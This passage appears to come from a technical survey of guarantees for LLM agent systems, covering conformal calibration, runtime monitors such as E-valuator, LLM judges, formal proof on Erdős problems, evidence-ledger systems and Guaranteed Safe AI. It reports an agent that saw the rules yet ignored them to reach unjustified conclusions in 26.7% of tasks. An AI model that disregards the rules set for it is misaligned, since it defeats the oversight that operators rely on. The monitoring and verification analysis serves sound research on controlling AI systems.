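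The software then finds the 128, 256 and 512 calibration debates with the most similar numbers after the same round. For each group, it takes the share of debates whose answer after that round was correct and subtracts one allowance for differences between the debates and another for sampling error. The highest of the three results is the lower bound on the probability that the current answer is correct. If this bound reaches 1 − α, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise the agents continue to another round or, after the fourth, the system defers to a person.

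The guarantee makes four assumptions:

- Exchangeability: calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable. The rounds within one debate may depend on each other in any way.
- No hidden information: the current answer and the two summary numbers depend only on what has happened in the debate so far.
- Local similarity: the first allowance is large enough to cover the difference in accuracy between the new debate and its neighbours.
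- Adequate summary: when the system is ready to act, the full debate never implies a probability of being correct that is more than ε lower than the two numbers imply.

Under these assumptions,

Pr(system acts and is wrong) ≤ δ + α + ε.

Here δ accounts for a misleading calibration sample, α is the error that the threshold allows, and ε accounts for information lost in the summary. Wang and colleagues call the total the budget, β, and fix δ at 0.03 and ε at 0.02. If either of the last two assumptions can fail, the probability that it fails adds to the bound.

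The last assumption is very demanding if taken literally. A debate transcript usually identifies the question, and the question has a fixed answer, so the probability that the current answer is correct, given the full transcript, is either 0 or 1. Every confident mistake would then break the assumption, and the bound would have to include the probability of the mistakes it is supposed to limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostic tests can expose a poor summary but can't prove that the loss of information is small.

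They tested the system on six benchmarks, averaging the results over ten random divisions of the questions.

| Benchmark | Error if it always answers after round four | Budget β | Questions acted on | Accuracy when it acts | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% | 2.3% |
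| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 83% | 9.4% |

The system made far fewer errors than the budgets allowed, but a system that never deferred and always answered after the last round would also have met every budget. On ARC-Challenge, such a system would be wrong 5% of the time, and the limit was 22%. Wang and colleagues say the very large budgets for MuSR and GPQA are signs of too little calibration data and are not meant for real use.

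They emphasise that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks. But this low usage follows largely from how they chose each budget. Using training data, they picked the setting that acted most often while using at most 10% of the budget. When they tuned simpler confidence thresholds to act equally often, accuracy on the answers acted on differed from the system's by at most 1.6 percentage points. Their claimed advantage is that a user can set the budget before deployment, without searching for a threshold.

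With these settings, the system would never act under a budget below 12.6%, however accurate the agents were. Even if all 512 neighbouring debates ended in correct answers, the allowance for sampling error would be 7.6 percentage points, so the lower bound could not exceed about 92%. In a separate test with a budget of 15%, the system acted on 75% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions and was right on 99% of those.

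### Checking a run while it is under way

Testers often look at results as they arrive, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a test designed for a fixed number of observations loses its guarantee if the reviewer may stop at any time. Suppose a developer keeps testing a system until it gets 59 tasks right in a row. A system that is right only 90% of the time will get such a streak after about 5,000 tasks on average, so the streak would not support a 95% success rate.

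Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, designed a test that stays valid when a program checks an agent after every step. A verifier scores each step, and the program uses the scores to decide whether to stop the run because it is likely to fail. For the scores up to step t, it estimates the ratio

Mₜ = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run).

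If the ratio were exact, stopping whenever it reached 1/α would interrupt at most a share α of successful runs, however often the program checked. But the program has to estimate the ratio from examples, so it allows for error by setting the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run. With probability at least 1 − δ, this threshold interrupts at most a share α of future successful runs. This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful calibration runs, or 59 when α and δ are both 5%, by the same calculation as for 59 straight successes.

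Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six data sets. One test used questions that require facts from several documents, with a 40% limit on false alarms. Stopping whenever the verifier's own score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but interrupted 60% of successful ones, while E-valuator caught 78% and interrupted 31%. On competition mathematics, the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49% with E-valuator, and it used 84% as much text.

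The guarantee limits how often the program stops a correct run, but not how often it lets a wrong one finish. In the example with documents, E-valuator let through 69% of correct runs and 22% of wrong ones, so passing multiplied the odds that a run was correct by only about three. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can limit missed failures instead by swapping the roles of correct and wrong runs. The calibration set would then need 59 failing runs, and a system that fails 5% of the time would take about 1,200 runs to produce them.

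### When calibration stops applying

A certificate from calibration data applies only to one version of a system on one kind of task. Updating a model can invalidate the certificate even if the new model is better. Suppose the old model produced 1,000 answers and returned 600 of them, 30 of which were wrong, which meets a 5% target. The new model makes half as many errors across all 1,000 answers, including those it withholds, but it is more confident, so it returns 900 answers, 72 of which are wrong. Its error rate on returned answers is 8%, so the developer has to recalibrate.

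The tasks can also change while the system stays the same. If users send a system mostly the questions they could not answer themselves, those questions will be harder than a random calibration sample. In the example with hard tasks, a vote among 13 agents is wrong on about 4% of tasks. If the share of hard tasks rose from 4% to 20%, the vote would be wrong on about 20%. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, whose reliability differs greatly between users. They said nobody could predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

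Kotte measured the effect by calibrating on one data set and testing on another, in 16 cases where the overall error rate was above the target. The error rate among returned answers exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not fix this at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A separate monitor that received the correct result for every task certified none of the 16 cases, and so avoided false certificates, but an operator would need a steady supply of marked answers to run it.

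Dependence between steps makes a calibration set look larger than it is. A tester who collects 100 runs of 50 steps each might count them as 5,000 separate trials. If errors within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of voters gives the equivalent of about 196 independent steps. The act-or-defer system and E-valuator avoid this problem by treating a whole debate or run as one calibration case. The problem returns if separate runs influence one another, for example through a shared memory. Bensalem and colleagues list extending probabilistic guarantees to multi-agent settings as an open problem.

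*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses how separate checks on each stage of a system can control the risk of the whole procedure. A later stage often receives only the tasks that an earlier one declined, so calibrating it on all tasks would make it look too accurate. The developer also has to count each stage's errors as a share of all tasks. If the first stage answers 70% of tasks with a 2% error rate, and the second answers the other 30% with a 10% error rate, the total error rate is 1.4% + 3% = 4.4%.

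### When a model marks the answers

These methods need correct labels, and experts are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses verdicts from a verifier, which can be a language model, to update its decision to act or abstain. With a model as judge, the guarantee applies to the error rate measured by the judge's verdicts, which can differ from the true rate. If the judge accepts all correct answers and half of the wrong ones, a certified error rate of 5% allows a true rate of 10%. Developers can save money by having the judge check a random sample of answers, which preserves the guarantee but delays certification.

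A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Like any verifier, the judge accepts a share A = πc + (1 − π)f of the answers, where π is now the accuracy that the tester wants to know. Solving for π gives

π = (A − f) / (c − f).

If the judge accepts 90% of the answers, with c = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the corrected accuracy is 0.70/0.75, or 93.3%. The table shows the corrected accuracy for the same 90% acceptance rate if the judge's real error rates are different.

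| True-accept rate c | False-accept rate f | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 93.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 90.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 88.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.88 | 0.20 | 102.9% |

The last result is impossible, so a tester who obtained it would know that at least one of the rates was wrong or that the sample was too small. A tester could not detect these problems from the other results, which are all possible. Doubling f changes the result by only 2.4 percentage points because few of the answers are wrong, but small changes in c have a large effect. Errors in c matter most when the claimed accuracy is very high. If a judge wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand, a perfect system will appear to make about 1,000 errors per million answers.

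Estimating the judge's rates adds uncertainty too. If the tester has 1,000 judged answers and measures c on 200 correct answers and f on 200 wrong ones, the 95% interval around the 93.3% runs from about 89% to 98%. A test in which the judge finds no errors also has to be longer, because the judge may have missed some. With f = 0.20, supporting a 95% success rate takes 74 accepted answers in a row, instead of the 59 needed with a perfect judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the system and f is really 0.90, it takes 598.

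A tester can avoid relying on c and f by having experts mark separate random samples of the answers the judge accepted and rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and experts find that 96 of 100 sampled acceptances and 30 of the 100 rejections are correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 89.4%. The judge's mistakes can make this estimate less precise, but they can't bias it, because the experts decide which answers are correct.

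## Why open-ended tasks resist guarantees

Experts can mark a sample of answers only if they agree on what makes an answer correct. They agree on this for questions such as how many primes there are up to 181. But people also ask multi-agent systems for advice and plans, and a guarantee is difficult even to state for these tasks because experts may disagree about which answers are correct.

### One business decision

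Suppose a company that makes coffee machines asks a group of agents whether it should start selling in Poland. To guarantee the answer, the developer needs a specification. One candidate is that the company should enter the market if the *net present value* of doing so is positive:

NPV = R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ᵀ − C.

Here C is the cost of entry, R the yearly profit, T the number of years counted, and r the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less than earlier ones. Let C be €5 million and R €1.2 million. Over five years at a discount rate of 8%, the net present value is about −€0.2 million, so the company should stay out. Over six years it is about +€0.5 million, so the company should enter. It should also enter if the discount rate is 5% over five years. Mathematics does not determine T or r, and directors may also disagree about how much risk to accept. Two experts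 could therefore mark the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

The directors can settle this by choosing six years and 8%. The answer then depends on facts about the world. The profit of €1.2 million assumes that Poles buy 400,000 machines a year, that the company wins 3% of those sales and that it earns €100 on each machine. If it won only 2.6%, it would lose money by entering the market. Nobody can look up the share, because the company has not sold anything in Poland yet. More agents could check the calculation or vote on the forecast, but they still would not know the share.

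An agent could now translate the question into Lean and prove that, with these numbers, the net present value is positive. But if the directors wanted to know whether Poland is a better use of €5 million than a larger factory at home, the theorem answers a different question. Proving that the formal statement matches what the directors meant would require another formal statement of what they meant, and that translation would have the same problem. People can find mistakes by reading the statement carefully, trying it on cases with known answers or comparing it with a second translation, but these checks can't prove that no mistakes remain.

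Instead of proving correctness, the developer might use past tasks to estimate how often the system's advice is right, but it is unclear which tasks to use. If the company has entered three other countries and all three ventures succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Including other companies gives a larger sample, but the rate will depend on whether the developer counts all companies, all makers of kitchen appliances or only those that entered Poland. Many outcomes are also missing, because a company that follows advice to stay out of a market never learns whether entering would have been profitable.

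So the request lacks an agreed criterion, needs facts about the world, depends on a translation that nobody can formally check, and belongs to no defined population of similar tasks. Other tasks have only some of these problems. A forecast of rain tomorrow needs facts about the world, but people can agree on what counts as rain and compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather. A mathematical conjecture needs no such facts, and mathematicians agree that a valid proof settles it, so conjectures are good for studying the translation step alone.

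### Correct answers to the wrong question

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,179 problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind agent, Aletheia, was run in December 2025 on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. Aletheia's own verifier, which worked in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows:

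| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers. Only 13 of the remaining 63 (21%) answered the intended question.

Many of the 50 misses were avoidable. They came mostly from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, and Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site. Other misses came from errors in copying the problems or in Erdős's own writing. For example, Problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial proof that it does, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording was flawed. The corrected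 version of a stronger form of the question adds one short condition on the number of points in the graph.

Even an answer to the intended question may not be what the user wanted. Someone who submits an open problem usually hopes for a new result, but eight of the 13 good answers repeated solutions already in the literature. Feng and colleagues first counted nine new autonomous solutions and later reduced the count to five. Checking for earlier solutions took them longer than checking the mathematics. A formal proof does not show whether it is new.

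Searching for a formal proof can expose a bad translation, so Feng and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that formal verification can't help with any of these difficulties. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports that agents searching for proofs in Lean solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems they attempted, for a few hundred dollars each. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the agents were also good at catching flawed formalizations. An agent that proves a famous conjecture in three lines, or refutes it with a tiny example, has probably found a mistake in the formal statement. Such a warning is less likely when the wrong statement is about as hard as the right one.

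Developers can also choose the statements to be proved instead of leaving that choice to the agents. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), the agents received two research papers on Erdős problems and a separate file of the statements to prove. They proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. To check whether the result means what the papers claim, a mathematician has to read the seven statements and the definitions they use, but not the proofs.

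None of these counts gives an error rate for the next conjecture. The figures of 9 out of 353 and 13 out of 700 come from different systems, procedures and selections of problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes the community's list of AI results on Erdős problems as a record of varied activity and examines the results case by case.

Ren (2026) measured the translation step directly for simpler statements in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*. Language models translated 120 questions about data tables, such as which state has the highest rate of a disease, into Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave four translations with the wrong meaning (3.3%), and a Claude Opus model gave two (1.7%). With so few errors, the true rates could be as high as about 8% and 6%. Ren had selected the questions for being unambiguous, but five turned out to be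 ambiguous. The reference translations also came from a pipeline built on language models, which could hide mistakes that the models share. At a rate of 3.3%, a market report with 30 such claims would contain one mistranslation on average.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computability theory sets a different limit on guarantees. Some properties of a program depend only on what it does, not on how it is written. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

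Suppose a program D could always decide whether another program correctly counts the primes up to every number it is given. For any program P, we could write a program Q that takes a number, runs P, and then counts the primes up to that number if P finishes. Q would be correct for every number if and only if P finishes, so applying D to Q would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so D can't exist.

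The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program is correct, as Claude models did for the proof checker con-leche. It also allows a kernel to check a given proof, which takes a finite number of mechanical steps. A tool can even accept every program as input, as long as it sometimes answers "unknown". Type checkers in programming languages similarly reject some programs that would have run without trouble.

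The theorem also does not explain why language models are hard to verify. If a model has fixed weights, fixed random seeds and a limit on the length of its inputs and outputs, someone could in principle run it on every input. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens. Checking the outputs would also require a specification that separates good ones from bad ones. The question about Poland lacks such a specification, and even a procedure that could decide every property of every program would not provide one.

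### Guarantees relative to recorded evidence

Some developers guarantee only that an answer follows from recorded evidence under fixed rules, not that it is correct. *PRIME: Towards Verifiable Evidence-Grounded Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) offers this guarantee for agents that check records against an organization's requirements. This PRIME is unrelated to the system of the same name that checks agents' work on sorting and similar procedures.

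In Khosravi and Huo's example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and one of two further sets of evidence: a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or a link to a published advisory. PRIME fixes the acceptable combinations of evidence, which they call *evidence routes*, before any checking begins. The agent chooses which checks to run. A separate program records the results in a ledger and does not report a conclusion until the ledger contains all the evidence required by one route to that conclusion or to a stronger one.

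Khosravi and Huo prove that this holds whatever the agent does. They also warn that "authorization is not truth", and give a union bound on the remaining error:

P(user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(the recorded evidence is wrong).

The bound assumes that the recording program works as designed and that the text shown to the user expresses only authorized conclusions.

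On 480 tasks built from public records, an agent that could see the rules and its own ledger, but was free to ignore them, reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time. PRIME reported none. The test's design guaranteed this zero, because the rules that controlled PRIME also defined the correct answers and every check was exact. The informative result is the 26.7%, which shows that an agent given the rules may not follow them.

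In another test, some of the checks required a language model to judge passages of text. PRIME then reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of 240 tasks, no better than the 4.2% for the agent without enforcement. About one in ten judgements entered in the ledger was wrong, and the program can't correct a judgement after accepting it. Requiring a second, matching judgement reduced the rate of unjustified conclusions to 0.8%.

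Khosravi and Huo also had a language model write the rules from a US regulation on when clinical trials must publish their results. On 1,999 registered trials, these rules led to 70 conclusions stronger than an independent tracker's verdict. In 55 of these, the trial had filed a certification, which comes with deadline extensions that the model's rules omitted. On 600 of the trials, PRIME with the remaining checks completed reported unsupported conclusions at a rate of 3.2%. The agent free to ignore the rules reported none, but it scored much lower on reaching the conclusions that the evidence supported.

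Ren's system, EG-VAR, applies the same idea to data tables. When an agent looks something up, ordinary software runs the query and issues a record of the result that the agent can't forge. Each table has rules that translate a record about a cell, such as "this row contains Alabama", into a statement about the world. The agent then writes a proof that its answer follows from these statements. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the system labels the answer VERIFIED, and otherwise it abstains.

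Each VERIFIED answer therefore rests on values that the software actually retrieved and on valid inferences. Ren's guarantee does not cover whether the formal claim matches the user's question, whether the translation rules for the table are right, or whether the data are accurate. When Ren supplied correct formal versions of 120 questions, EG-VAR got all of them right, while an agent with the same tools but no proofs got 114 right. When a language model translated the questions instead, EG-VAR's accuracy was 84.2% with Sonnet and 87.5% with Opus.

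Ren also changed values in the tables to contradict well-known facts, such as by listing Italy's gross domestic product as $50. EG-VAR followed the altered tables on all 20 questions in this set. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools followed them on 16 and gave the real-world answer on the other four, while one built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them on all 20. An auditor checking what a company's accounts contain needs a system that follows its source, but this also means EG-VAR will label a false statement VERIFIED if the table is wrong.

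### Guarantees of consistency

Some answers combine logic with common sense, so no table contains all the evidence needed to check them. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into small claims and sorts them by kind. It translates the logical claims into formal logic and passes them to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A group of language models judges the claims that rely on common sense. Formal guarantees therefore cover only part of the answer, and the rest depends on agreement among models, whose errors may be correlated.

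The solver checks whether an answer's claims are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true. Suppose an answer claims that Poles buy 400,000 coffee machines a year, that the company will win 3% of the market and that it will sell 15,000 machines. These claims can't all be true, since 3% of 400,000 is 12,000. VERGE looks for a smallest set of claims to change so that the rest become consistent, but here changing any one of the three would work, so the solver can't determine which number to correct. If the answer had given 12,000 sales, the claims would be consistent, but the company might still win only 1% of the market.

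Singh and colleagues also compare several models' translations of an answer and test whether they are logically equivalent. This catches differences in meaning that a comparison of wording would miss. But if every model misreads the question in the same way, the translations will agree. On reasoning benchmarks with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, VERGE improved performance by 18.7% on average over a single attempt, but this average gives no bound for a particular answer.

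*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) applies the check while the model is still writing. Before the model chooses its next token, a program called an oracle consults a knowledge base and marks each possible token as safe or unsafe. The model may use only safe ones. Three agents, which check facts, mathematics and coherence, can share the oracle's role, and a token then needs approval from all three.

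The paper's main theorem states that, if the oracle is sound, every text the system produces is consistent with the knowledge base. The paper defines a text as consistent when the oracle has approved it at every stage, so the proof shows little more than that a system which adds only approved tokens produces approved text. The hard part is building the oracle, which would have to judge unfinished sentences such as "There are 4", which could become "There are 42 primes" or "There are 43 primes". If the knowledge base contained the wrong count, the oracle would block the right answer.

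Alpay and Alakkad acknowledge that an oracle with a blind spot can let a contradiction through. They also include a table showing accuracy rising from 72% to 89%, but they present it as a numerical example rather than an experimental result, so it is not evidence that the method works.

### Checking an explanation of code

Questions about software ought to be easier, since the code itself contains most of the relevant facts. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, check the explanations that an agent gives for its answers about code. An explanation is correct if two implications hold:

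what the code does ⇒ what the agent claims,

what the agent claims ⇒ the property in question.

One example is a loop that reads characters from a text, with the condition `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The program evaluates this condition from left to right, so it reads character i before it checks that i is within the text. If the starting position lies beyond the end, the read is unsafe. In several runs, agents built on Google's Gemini models assumed that the length check came first and concluded that the read was safe.

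Sistla and colleagues' system tests only the second implication. A language model extracts the agent's claims as formal statements, and a logic program determines whether the property follows from them. If the agent claims that the length check comes first, safety follows, so this test alone would accept the faulty explanation. Compilers and other analysis tools could test the first implication, but Sistla and colleagues leave this to future work. They also assume that the user supplies the property to check. Specifying the property is fairly simple for a memory error, but a question such as whether a change makes the code easier to read brings back the problem of specification.

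The method validated the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 questions about uninitialized variables. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent, the agent was wrong eight times. The method caught six of these errors and missed two, a false-accept rate of 25%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 65%.

### Arguments with unproved premises

In all of these systems, a valid argument starts from premises that someone has to accept without proof. The theorem about Poland has four of them. Suppose the company's analysts assign them these probabilities:

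| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Entry costs at most €5 million | 90% |
| Poles buy at least 400,000 machines a year for six years | 90% |
| The company earns at least €100 per machine | 85% |
| It wins at least 3% of the market | 70% |

The proof shows that the net present value is positive whenever all four premises hold. By the Fréchet bound, the probability that they all hold is between 35% and 70%; it would be 48% if they were independent. The proof therefore guarantees only a 35% probability of a positive value. The true probability may be higher, because entry could also pay if, for example, the company won a smaller share of a larger market.

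Machine-checking adds very little here. If an unchecked calculation had a 1% chance of containing an error, proving it correct would raise the guaranteed probability from 34% to 35%, while a good survey of Polish customers might raise it much more.

EG-VAR grades evidence by quality, and a conclusion can't receive a higher grade than its weakest premise. This prevents an agent from turning a plausible guess into a verified claim. But the grade doesn't reflect the number of premises, so a conclusion that needs many premises can still be poorly supported even if each is fairly strong.

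Mathematicians state unproved premises in the theorem so readers can see what the result depends on. For example, Aletheia's proof of the stronger form of problem 75 contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the *continuum hypothesis*, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. The repaired theorem states this assumption. An agent's business advice may depend on just as many assumptions without listing them.

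### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

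The record of verified software gives some support to this proposal. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and most of it has a machine-checked proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that the proof did not cover, and the proof had removed a kind of error that was common in the other compilers.

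Proofs have also become much easier to produce. Writing one for a substantial program used to take specialists years, but language models now write most of the code and proofs for some verified software, including con-leche. A specification is usually much shorter than the program it describes, so people can focus their review on it, and they can reuse it. Ren expects reviewers to check the translation rules for a data source once, and agents to rely on those rules for every later question.

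The main objection is that nobody has proved the specification or the world model correct. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, which came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software, the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. Those specifications described computers exchanging messages, which is far simpler than describing how an AI system might harm people. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that for most threats from AI nobody has an accurate enough model or the measurements to put into it.

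The union bound shows how much this matters:

The probability of harm is at most the sum of three probabilities: the probability of harm according to the world model, the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and the probability that the specification leaves out the harm.

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, assuming its world model is accurate. If there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, the overall bound is still about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it. Evidence for the 1% figure has to come from tests and experience, which are scarce for rare disasters and for systems that change their surroundings as they act.

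Supporters can reply that a useful specification need not cover everything that could go wrong. The coffee-machine company can't specify a wise decision about Poland, but it can specify that no agent may commit more than €5 million without a director's signature. The payment software could come with a proof that it enforces this limit. The proof would depend on every payment passing through that software and on the signature being genuine, and the company's auditors can check both.
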